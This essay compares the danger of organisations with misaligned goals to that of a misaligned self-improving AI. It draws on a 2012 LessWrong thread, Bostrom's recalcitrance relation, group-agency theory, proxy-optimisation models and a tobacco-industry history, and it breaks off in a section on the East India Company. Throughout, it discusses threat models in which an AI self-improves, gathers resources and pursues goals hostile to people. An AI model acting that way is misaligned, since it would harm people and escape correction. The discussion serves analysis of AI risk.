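# Whether organisations with misaligned values are as dangerous as a misaligned AI

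## The question and where it came from

Companies, governments and political movements can do things that no single person can, and some of them pursue goals that conflict with what people value. Researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar-sounding worry, that a machine more capable than any human could work towards ends that nobody would endorse. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether the two dangers are comparable. One answer is that organisations with bad goals are a reason for worry, but that an AI might be able to substantially improve its own intelligence, which most organisations cannot do, and that this would make it the greater danger.

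An agent is usually called "misaligned" when it pursues goals that conflict with human values, whether or not anyone intends harm. A chemical company that poisons a river because clean disposal costs more is misaligned, even if all its employees care about the river. Around 2012, writers mostly used "unfriendly" instead, and shortened "unfriendly AI" to "UFAI".

### The argument of the LessWrong post

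The answer above comes from a comment thread. Around the end of 2012 a user called sbenthall published *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. The post opens with a restatement of the standard case for worrying about AI, which sbenthall credited to Luke Muehlhauser, then head of a research group called the Singularity Institute, and his co-author Anna Salamon. It has four steps:

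1. Machines are becoming more intelligent.
2. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a machine some way past the human level will work to enhance itself and will gather resources for the purpose.
3. If the machine's goals are too unlike human ones, the result could be a disaster for humanity.
4. They probably will be too unlike human ones unless people take precautions.

sbenthall did not dispute the logic. The "not worried" of the title meant that a related problem deserved the worry more: the world already contains intelligences above the human level, many of them probably unfriendly, and they are already competing for computing resources. They are organisations. The vague word was deliberate, because LessWrong discouraged political argument and naming particular companies or governments would have started one. (One reader complained that without examples the claim was hard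 to judge.)

In sbenthall's definition, an organisation is a group of people who coordinate somehow, together with the information technology they use. Rules and records belong in the definition too, since a group relies on them as much as on its computers. If a company's data centres are part of the company, not all of its thinking happens in human heads. By the same reasoning, a company that built a self-improving AI would itself be a self-improving organisation, and the organisation and the AI would no longer be separate things to compare. The comparison therefore only makes sense if "organisation" means a group in which people still do most of the judging and deciding. A group of AI agents with roles and a shared task, as in a company, is a separate case.

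sbenthall gave two reasons to think that organisations are intelligent. Economists routinely model them as having preferences, meaning that they rank outcomes and choose the ones they rank higher. They also have a lot of "optimisation power", the capacity to push the world towards those outcomes. And they try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. If some of them have motives very unlike a person's (sbenthall's word was "mean"), the standard case applies to them unchanged, and anyone who accepts it for machines has a reason to fear some organisations today.

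The idea was already circulating. *The UFAI among us*, also on LessWrong, treats corporations as AIs made of people. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), describes corporations as intelligent agents that already share the world with humans.

One commenter under sbenthall's post called the whole argument silly because leaders have goals, which often conflict with those of their followers, but the organisation itself has none. sbenthall found this the most threatening objection, and answered that in some groups, such as open-source software projects, developers decide by consensus and there is no autocrat whose goals could be mistaken for the group's. sbenthall's argument requires some organisations to be collective agents, which form goals and judgements and act on them in a way not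 reducible to any one member. If no real organisation fits that description, "misaligned organisation" just means an organisation with misaligned leaders.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Before the post appeared, sbenthall asked Muehlhauser in conversation whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser's answer depended on his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of environments and constraints. Humans are slower and weaker than many animals, but humans rather than chimpanzees or blue whales steer the future of the planet because they are more intelligent in this sense.

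By that standard, a superhuman agent has to match or beat people at almost every skill they use to reach their goals. Organisations are not that broadly skilled. Some are better than the median human at digging oil wells, but it would be unusual for one to also be the best at composing music, proving theorems, playing the stock market and writing novels. Muehlhauser added that organisations consist of people and so inherit their limits. People fall short of cognitive scientists' standards of rationality, and their brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI's hardware could fill a warehouse.

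sbenthall replied that only the skills relevant to an agent's goals should count. An oil company loses nothing by being unable to write a symphony. As for skulls, many organisations already own the warehouses.

That reply is only half convincing. Breadth matters to danger because opponents change the situation, and an agent with one strong skill is stuck once they find a setting where that skill is useless. Another commenter improved Muehlhauser's point by making it about acquiring skills rather than having them. The chess computer Deep Blue could never learn anything except chess, while people can learn the flute even though their remote ancestors never encountered one. sbenthall answered that an organisation that needs a flute player hires one. Hiring is a real kind of versatility, and probably the main kind that organisations have, but it is limited to abilities that some person or machine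 already has. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches roughly the same conclusion, that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, though they are strong examples of collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group as distinct from that of its members.

In the thread, Muehlhauser declined to argue about definitions and sent readers to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done the most to develop the case for worrying about unfriendly AI. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Yudkowsky said that to convince an investor it had even a tiny chance, the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, a standard few real companies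 would meet.

A commenter, Ilya Shpitser, was happy to call Google a superhuman intelligence and suggested starting the work on friendliness there. North Korea, Microsoft and the United Nations are all processes that pursue goals, and they vary in capability and unfriendliness. None is about to run out of control overnight, researchers can study them with ordinary empirical methods, and people can still understand their goals. If nobody can make these friendly, Shpitser argued, there is no hope of doing it with an AI that rapidly improves itself. Muehlhauser thought that people could make progress on friendliness, but not by making a corporation friendly as a test, because working out what friendliness requires probably takes a superintelligence. Someone else objected that the AI problem is easier in one respect, since the parts of a computer follow instructions exactly. That objection fits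 the hand-written programs people then had in mind better than the trained neural networks that came later.

### Granting the danger, denying that it is equal

The claim appears in a comment whose writer agreed that organisations with values hostile to human ones are a good reason for worry, but thought them less dangerous than an unfriendly AI (UFAI), "because most organizations cannot modify their own intelligence very well". The commenter argued that an organisation's hardware is still mostly people, and that relying heavily on algorithms instead does not always work out well, though this reflected the algorithms of the day rather than what algorithms could become. The commenter added that many people work to hinder dangerous organisations, and that because these organisations depend on people, they have produced only a few threats to humanity's existence.

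Stating the claim precisely requires three terms. Self-modification is a deliberate change an agent makes to how it thinks and decides, not only to what it does. A retailer modifies itself in this sense when it replaces its method of choosing where to open shops, but not when it simply opens a new one. Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find. An intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is recursive self-improvement fast enough to leave all rivals far behind. The LessWrong slang for it is "foom". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used Good's phrase for a fairly rapid transition from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Every existing organisation is closer to the human level than to the level of those systems.

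A simple relation helps to show what separates the three. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known book on the subject, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written against its argument, sets out Bostrom's central proposition as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows linearly, and if recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down. An agent can therefore keep improving itself indefinitely without an intelligence explosion.

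Bostrom counts governments, as well as human beings and computers, as potential intelligent systems, so the relation applies to both organisations and AI. He expects recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for humans because of the physical properties of computers. In these terms, the comment amounts to saying that organisations have high recalcitrance because of the people inside them. *Don't Fear the Reaper* also criticises Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a measurable way. So the relation can show where two people disagree, but it cannot settle who is right.

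The thread did not settle the question either, but it narrowed the disagreement. sbenthall insisted that organisations improve themselves all the time, citing cases like the developers of Git, a tool for managing software, who use Git to improve Git. An opponent conceded that organisations improve themselves recursively, but argued that none has ended up extremely far above where it started. Another commenter blamed drifting goals for that. sbenthall agreed that the remaining question was whether organisations face a much lower ceiling on self-improvement than an AI would.

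There was also a disagreement about whether to compare organisations with present or future machines. Tim Tyler, who had been making similar arguments about self-improving systems since 2009, said that existing organisations were better candidates for self-improvement than existing machines, which still needed people for any extended run of improvements. This was hard to deny in 2012, but the reply was that the discussion was about future machines. Both points are fair, and together they show that the original claim is conditional. It compares existing organisations with an AI that nobody had yet built, and is about which would be worse if both existed. It doesn't cover how likely such an AI is or how soon it might come.

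### What "as dangerous" could mean

Some of the disagreement in the thread comes from people comparing different things under one word. There are at least four of them.

**Expected harm** is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. One commenter put the death toll from unfriendly organisations so far in the tens of millions, and much higher on a generous count. A low probability of enormous harm can produce a similar expected toll. Suppose, using invented figures, that organisations are certain to kill a million people a year, which is 100 million in a century, and that an AI has a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people in that century. The AI's expected toll is 80 million, slightly below that of the organisations. It would be higher than theirs if the AI's chance were two per cent, or if one also counted the people who would have been born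 later. A difference in the ability to self-modify does not decide this comparison on its own, because the answer depends so heavily on a probability that nobody knows well.

The **worst case** is the most harm an agent could do, however unlikely. The usual reference point here is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. sbenthall summarised one opponent's view as being that a rogue AI could kill everybody, while a dominant organisation would at least keep some people alive. sbenthall replied that a dominant organisation would already have gathered the world's resources in one place, ready for a rogue AI to seize, and that only someone with no stake in present struggles for power could treat total extinction as the one thing that matters. The second reply is about priorities and does not refute the difference in worst cases.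 Another participant, while arguing for the other side, mentioned in passing a better reason to doubt that difference: nuclear-armed states are already close to catastrophically dangerous, and they became so without redesigning their own minds.

Speed here means how much time people have between noticing a danger and suffering it. The argument from self-modification applies most directly to speed. The commenter who wrote about drifting goals thought a recursively improving machine was the bigger threat, because most other forms of self-improvement happen on human time scales and so do not leave people completely helpless. Training staff or reorganising takes an organisation months or years. This slowness protects people from an organisation's growth in ability, but not from weapons it already has.

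**Recoverability** is whether people can put things right afterwards. It differs from the worst case, since a permanent world dictatorship might kill relatively few people and still count as an existential catastrophe. The commenter who gave the death toll thought that humanity had been winning its long fight against unfriendly organisations over the last few hundred years, and said the threat from AI was "sudden and irreversible" if the Singularity Institute's argument was correct. The historical claim is based on organisations that had rivals and needed the cooperation of people who could refuse, desert or rebel. It is weaker evidence about an organisation that had no rivals and didn't need such people.

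## How an organisation comes to have goals that people do not share

The commenter under sbenthall's post objected that only leaders have goals. If so, the remedy for a misaligned organisation is to replace its leaders. The objection raises a philosophical question, whether a group can have a goal at all, and a factual one, how far real organisations do what their leaders want.

### Whether a group can have goals at all

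In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it meets three conditions. It has beliefs, meaning internal states that represent how things are. It has desires or goals, meaning states that represent how it would like things to be. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in a way that fits its beliefs. It does not need to be conscious or have a brain. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets the conditions. A company that wants to keep its customers, believes a rival is about to undercut it and lowers its prices seems to meet them too.

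A sentence about what a company wants or believes could be shorthand for what its managers want and believe. List argues that if nobody can explain how a thing behaves without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one, much as physicists accept gravity because they need it to explain how things move. Like sbenthall, he points to economists' models of firms, and he adds that scholars of international relations treat states as rational agents too. A profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

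This test excludes some groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because crediting the crowd with a purpose explains nothing. Villagers who club together to provide a public good are not one either, because their individual aims explain what they do. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as treating it as one is necessary to explain what it does overall.

A sceptic can reply that economists only talk this way for convenience. A stronger argument comes from voting. Suppose a company's three directors are deciding whether to build a factory. They agree that they should build it if and only if demand for the product will hold up (P) and the site is safe (Q). A vote on "P and Q" is therefore a vote on whether to build.

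| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". List gives the same case with three judges instead of directors, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. Philip Pettit, who developed this theory of group agency with List, calls it the discursive dilemma, because he thinks any group can run into it when its members try to form a joint view.

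A company cannot act on a contradiction, so the board needs a procedure for resolving it. If it votes on P and Q separately and accepts whatever follows, it builds the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not. If it votes only on whether to build, it doesn't build, and has to deny P or Q, although a majority accepts each. Under either procedure, the company ends up with a set of judgements that at most one director shares in full. Pettit gives a more extreme case, in which three members vote on three premises that are all necessary for a conclusion, and each member rejects a different premise. Each premise passes by two votes to one, which commits the group to a conclusion that every member rejects.

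A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, restate a theorem they had proved two years earlier: no procedure for combining people's judgements on connected questions can always give consistent results and also meet a few minimal conditions. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the full list of requirements that conflict:

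- The procedure works for any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- It always gives the group a consistent and complete set of views.
- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It settles each proposition only by what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

A group therefore has to give up one of these conditions, and Moen describes the options. With k propositions, a group can rule out contradictions by requiring a majority larger than (k − 1)/k. For three propositions that is more than two thirds, which means unanimity on a board of three, so the board would often have no view. Giving some members more weight wastes information that the others have. The two philosophers prefer to drop the last condition and let the group's view on one proposition depend on its views on others. Two companies whose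 directors think alike can then reach opposite decisions if their procedures differ. In this sense a group's judgement is not reducible to its members' judgements, because it also depends on the group's rules.

Moen rejects this conclusion because it assumes that people vote sincerely. Suppose the board votes on the premises, and director 2 cares mainly about stopping the factory. She can see how the vote will go, so she votes against P as well, even though she believes it. P fails, and the company rejects the factory with no contradiction to resolve. Director 3 could do the same with Q. Moen works through a case of this form, in which a committee decides whether to give a junior academic a permanent post. Under every procedure he tries, the committee refuses the post if its members care most about the conclusion and grants it if they care most about the premises.

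This is a good objection for small committees, but it depends on each member knowing how the others will vote and on the same people voting on everything. In a large company, the sales department may forecast demand while engineers certify the site, and a planning rule may combine the two results without either department seeing the other's work. Nobody is then well placed to vote strategically on the whole question.

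*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues instead that the core argument for irreducible group agents is invalid. Even if a group must often believe what few of its members believe, facts about the group might still reduce to facts about individuals. This may well be correct, but it matters less for how dangerous organisations are than for philosophy, because a group whose behaviour reduces to its members and their rules can still do something that hardly any of them wants.

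### Whether the goals are only the leaders'

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, is a well-known argument against the practical objection that organisations do what the people at the top want. Allison explained the crisis in three ways: as the choices of unified governments, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining between officials. Soviet leaders wanted their missiles in Cuba to stay secret until they were ready to fire. Yet the construction crews left the sites without camouflage and laid them out much as they did in the Soviet Union, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. The crews did this because they were building missile sites the way they always had, even though it worked against their leaders' goal.

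However, the state in Allison's evidence hid its missiles and revealed them at the same time, so it was not pursuing one goal very well. If organisations often behave like this, they are less like the single-minded agent in the AI argument than List suggests by comparing them to a rational chooser.

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of American government agencies, explains that routines develop because official goals are often too vague to guide daily work. Front-line staff therefore work out their tasks from the situations they face, their professional training and their colleagues' expectations. A new head with a different agenda has to change all of these influences and often cannot.

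Kuipers gives a simpler example. In 1985 Apple removed its founder, Steve Jobs, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that this was also a political struggle among senior managers, but he sees the struggle as how the company made its decision, just as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. The case shows that Apple was not identical with Jobs, but not that Apple's goals differed from those of the managers who won.

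Kuipers makes a more useful general point, that a chief executive keeps the job only while others see their actions as consistent with the company's goals. He also treats an organisation's independence from its individual members as a matter of degree: a tiny company is indistinguishable from its creator, while a company the size of General Motors is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. So the commenter was right about some organisations, but size is not the only factor. A dictatorship in which one person can dismiss everybody else is more like the tiny company than you would expect from its population.

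A reasonable working test is whether the behaviour continues after the leaders change. If it does, the goal must come from something other than the leaders, and replacing them will not fix the problem.

### Harm that costs the organisation nothing

One source of these goals is damage to other people that never appears in the organisation's accounts. Economists call this an externality.

A firm sells a product for 10 a unit, and making q units costs it q²/2. Each unit also does 6 worth of damage to people who neither make nor buy it. Suppose each unit is worth exactly 10 to its buyer, so buyers neither gain nor lose. The firm's profit is 10q − q²/2. Producing one more unit costs it roughly q, so it keeps expanding until q reaches 10. It then makes a profit of 50 and does damage of 60, so society loses 10 overall. If the firm had to pay for the damage, each extra unit would cost it q + 6, so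 it would stop at 4 units and society would gain 8.

Now suppose the firm finds a better process that halves its costs to q²/4.

| | Units | Profit before damage | Damage | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process, firm ignores damage | 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Old process, best for society | 4 | 32 | 24 | +8 |
| New process, firm ignores damage | 20 | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| New process, best for society | 8 | 64 | 48 | +16 |

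The firm has become better at pursuing the same goal, and society's loss has doubled. This can happen without anyone in the firm knowing about the damage. If the firm took the damage into account, the new process would double society's gain from 8 to 16. The gap between what society gets and what it could have had therefore grows from 18 to 36.

However, more ability does not always make a misaligned goal more harmful. In this example the firm earns an average profit of 5 a unit under both processes, so society loses overall only if the damage exceeds 5 a unit. If the damage were 3 a unit, the firm would still produce too much, but society would gain 20 under the old process and 40 under the new one. The outcome depends on how large the omission is compared with the good the organisation does. The standard worry about AI assumes that the omission is very large.

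Externalities are also the easiest kind of misalignment to correct, at least in theory. A tax of 6 a unit would make the firm choose the best level of output under either process, even if nobody inside it cared about the victims. The government only needs to know the size of the damage and be able to collect the tax.

### Targets that leave things out

The firm in the example has a clear goal and ignores something outside it. Often the people who set up an organisation do care about what it ignores, but they cannot write down everything they want, so they use a measurable proxy such as profit, exam results or the number of cases closed.

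In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the classic model of how employees respond when they are rewarded for only part of their job. In the model, a worker has several tasks that compete for the same time, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between preparing pupils for exams and teaching them to think for themselves. On a fixed salary, she will divide them however the school asks. If the school adds even a small bonus for exam results, she will spend all 40 hours on exam preparation. If teaching pupils to think for themselves is essential, the best contract in this model has no bonus, even if exam results measure exam preparation perfectly, because the other task is still unmeasured.

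The school can avoid the loss because its head knows what the bonus leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens if nobody steps in. The optimiser in their model is a robot, but they treat it as a black box that does whatever raises its score, so an organisation can take its place. People care about L features of the world, and the target covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The other assumptions are:

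- People are better off whenever any of the L features improves and the rest stay the same, and small changes have small effects.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
- The target rises with every feature it covers and ignores the others.
- The optimiser carries on until the target is as high as it can go, or keeps rising without limit, and nobody changes the target on the way.
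- For any level of well-being, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

Under these assumptions, optimising any incomplete target eventually drives people's well-being to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that a feature the target omits can fall far enough. Without the compactness assumption, the result does not hold for at least some incomplete targets.

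The proof starts with the set of possible states in which people are at or above the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest score on the target. Reducing an omitted feature a little further from that state frees resources for a feature the target covers, which raises the score. The new state is possible as long as the omitted feature has room to fall, and it scores higher than every state in the set. An optimiser that maximises the score must therefore end in a state where people are below the chosen level.

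Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks posts for users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the scores for these four features. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each feature. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and, if scores cannot fall below zero, reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls, ending in a loss whichever two features the target covers. Because of the early rise, a bad proxy can look successful for some time.

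The damage in my arithmetic stays modest because of the floor at zero, and the theorem's most alarming conclusion applies only where there is no such floor or a very low one. Real organisations also break other assumptions, mostly to people's benefit. A minimum wage or a pollution limit stops an omitted feature from falling too far, and people do change targets. Few organisations optimise completely. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023), Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, observes that people "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for settling on what is good enough.

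Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two such departures help. If the optimiser leaves the omitted features unchanged, and the target gives the other features the same value that people do, any gain on the target is a real gain. People can also keep revising the target so that it covers what matters most to them at the time. This produces steady improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources, it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and people remain able to change the target.

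Those last two conditions distinguish organisations from AI. Most organisations are slow enough to meet the condition on speed, but they can fail the other, for example by lobbying against the rules that would correct them. A rapidly self-improving AI might fail both.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal worth a large reward M, and a stepping stone that is useful only for reaching that goal. Each time the agent goes for the goal, it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, but it can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. If the proxy gives a reward of just M/20 for being on the stepping stone, the policy with the highest average score stays there and never goes for the goal. Money is such a stepping stone for most organisations. O'Reilly compares it to fuel in a car, which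 a driver has to watch but which is not the purpose of the trip.

### Selection for survival and growth

Many churches, unions and government departments put their own survival first, even though they have no profit target. Kuipers attributes this to what he calls a survival drive, which arises through selection without anyone having to design it. All such bodies can run out of money, merge with others or lose out to them, so the ones that exist today are mostly those that behaved in ways that kept them going.

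Selection can change what the typical organisation is like without changing any individual organisation. In an invented example, 100 firms start at equal size. Ten reinvest everything they can and grow by 8 per cent a year, while the other 90 spend more on their staff and neighbourhoods and grow by 3 per cent. After 50 years the ten firms own about 54 per cent of the total assets, up from 10 per cent. An organisation's own goals can also change, but through a separate process.

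Companies are especially suited to this kind of growth because they have no fixed lifespan, and compound interest becomes powerful after several decades. Kuipers also points out that "increasing shareholder value" in practice means increasing the company's assets, and so its power. If shareholders sold in large numbers, they would threaten the company's existence. One of a company's survival goals is therefore to persuade its owners to keep their money invested.

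Selection is weaker than this makes it sound. It works only if organisations differ in lasting ways and the less fit ones shrink or close, and government agencies rarely close. Survival and growth can also conflict. Wilson describes how J. Edgar Hoover, head of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, kept the bureau out of drug enforcement because he feared the work would corrupt his agents. The bureau gave up a chance to expand in order to protect its reputation.

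Kuipers thinks that short-sighted companies may lose out in the long run, and that evolution could eventually favour responsible companies that make each other follow the rules. He does not recommend waiting for this, because evolution is slow and works by eliminating failures, sometimes through the collapse of a whole environment.

He also argues that organisations get a survival drive from their history, whereas a robot may or may not have one, depending on how people design it. This difference shrinks if the argument that sbenthall restated is right, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would then gather resources for almost any goal its designers gave it.

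### What company law requires

People often say that the law obliges directors to maximise profit, and they usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and use the money to expand production and cut the price of his cars. The Dodge brothers, who were shareholders, sued. The court held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It said that directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not replace it with another, and it ordered the company to pay a dividend.

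The court also let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that judges are not business experts. That half of the decision reflects the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors have acted in the company's best interests unless someone proves otherwise. A board that raises wages can argue that better pay keeps good staff. Kuipers suggests that a company with large holdings of farmland or coastal property could justify spending heavily on climate change. Drawing on several legal scholars, he concludes that a company may lawfully consider its employees, customers and the wider community, as long as the directors can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders.

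The law limits how far directors can put other aims ahead of shareholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of a minority shareholder. Most other disputes concern takeovers. Under *Unocal* (1985), a board that fights a takeover must show that the company faces a threat and that its response is reasonable, and it may consider the effects on employees and the community. Under *Revlon* (1986), once a sale is inevitable, the board must seek the highest price. In practice, directors are much safer legally if they justify a generous policy as good business rather than as generosity.

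American law therefore points companies towards profit without requiring them to maximise it in each decision. O'Reilly sees pay as the stronger pressure. Companies give executives and board members share options, so the people who are supposed to restrain the pursuit of profit get rich from it. He says they have "the same reward function as the machine" they govern. He adds that attempts to impose environmental and social goals have had only limited effect while profit remains the overriding goal. Replacing executives often changes little because their successors get the same kind of contract. People can at least rewrite pay schemes and company law, although companies have a say in whether they do.

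### Companies as "slow AIs"

Two science-fiction writers have claimed that the runaway machines people fear already exist, in the form of companies. Charles Stross calls companies "slow AIs", and Ted Chiang made a similar case in a BuzzFeed essay, *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*. Both were responding to fears like the one in Bostrom's thought experiment, where an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources and decides that people are in the way. Chiang thought this described a modern company rather well, with money in place of paperclips. He concluded that technology billionaires who feared AI had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", by imagining that a superintelligent machine would behave as their own businesses do.

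Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of the comparison, agreeing that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers that can know what people value without acting on it. Facebook, for example, consists of people who know that meaningful offline relationships make people happy, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

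Alexander rejected the step from this likeness to the conclusion that fears about AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in important ways, but nobody takes that as proof that fusion plants will never exist. If one kind of optimiser already ignores human values, it is more plausible that another kind could. He also dismissed the psychological explanation, because a determined critic can find projection behind any belief. The explanation is historically wrong too, since Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest.

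Alexander wins the argument about AI, but he did not answer everything in Chiang's essay. A reader pointed out under his post that Chiang's main subject was capitalism, and that "capitalism is dangerous in the way people say AI is" gives no reason to think AI is safe. Another said that Stross had never used the analogy to dismiss AI and had treated the history of companies as a guide to how AI might develop. Neither side tried to work out which danger is greater.

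The claim that companies are single-minded is also too strong. Directors have legal room to pursue goals other than profit, staff follow habits that have little to do with it, and Kuipers, who takes the comparison with intelligent agents seriously, thinks that many companies are good neighbours. If the trouble is a target that omits some of what people value, a government ministry, which may also control police, has the same problem when it must meet a production quota, so the problem also arises outside capitalism.

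Companies build and own most AI systems, and in his essay O'Reilly expects those systems to inherit their owners' objectives. If he is right, a misaligned company could produce a misaligned AI.

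## What harm such organisations have done

An organisation can have a bad goal and still do little damage because it is weak, incompetent or closely watched. Judging how much harm such organisations do in practice therefore requires historical evidence. The cases below are the American cigarette makers, a trading company that governed part of India, a Japanese religious movement, and the nuclear and biological weapons programmes of states.

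### The tobacco companies

In 1999 the US government sued the main American cigarette makers and two of their trade bodies under a racketeering law that Congress had written with organised crime in mind. After a trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for about fifty years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, an appeals court upheld part of her judgment in 2009 and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

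The companies' goal was profit. Kessler wrote that they had sold their products with a "single-minded focus on their financial success", as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group.

They also knew what they were doing. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the presidents of five companies met in 1953 to plan a response to public worry about smoking, and hired a public relations firm to help. They agreed that no company would advertise its brand as less risky than the others. In January 1954 the manufacturers published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they claimed that nobody had proved cigarettes cause lung cancer and that more research was needed. They held this position for more than forty years, while their own research made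 them increasingly sure that smoking causes disease, which they treated as fact in internal documents.

The tobacco companies deceived smokers about low-tar cigarettes. By the early 1970s they knew that people who switch to these brands take more puffs and inhale more deeply to get their usual nicotine, and so take in about as much tar as before. For some time the companies understood this better than health researchers or regulators did, yet they went on selling the brands to smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of giving up. However, the government did not persuade Kessler that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous cigarette designs.

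The cigarette makers' executives knew about the damage their companies were doing, whereas the polluting firm in the earlier example could do its damage without anyone inside knowing. Their knowledge mattered legally, because the Court of Appeals decided whether a company intended to defraud by looking at the state of mind of the particular officers and employees who made or approved its statements. Yet the policy outlasted several generations of executives, so by the test of whether behaviour continues after the leaders change, the goal did not belong only to the executives of 1953.

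WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. These estimates are uncertain. A year earlier, WHO's figure for second-hand smoke was 1.3 million, as PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* reported, and exposure cannot have risen by a quarter in a year. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) attributes 100 million deaths to tobacco in the twentieth century and projects one billion in the twenty-first if current trends continue.

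The lawsuit dealt with a smaller part of this harm, the deception of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the companies to publish a statement saying that smoking kills 1,200 Americans a day, which is about 440,000 a year. The worldwide toll also includes the customers of companies outside the case, such as China's state tobacco monopoly, which sells over 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes.

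The court did little to limit the harm. Before Kessler ruled, the appeals court had decided that the racketeering law did not allow the government to take the companies' past profits. Kessler imposed only minor sanctions and complained that this decision had limited her options, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She did ban descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The corrections appeared in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

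Public information, taxes and restrictions on smoking and advertising have probably done far more to reduce smoking. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and health, and under 12 per cent did in 2022. Most countries have joined a tobacco-control treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2003. But only 41 countries tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends, although it considers taxes the most cost-effective measure.

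### The East India Company and the Bengal famine

London merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. It later raised its own army and won battles in Bengal in 1757 and 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The company now had the main powers of a government, but it answered to shareholders in London. It wanted revenue to pay for its army, trade and dividends, and many of its officers were making private fortunes.

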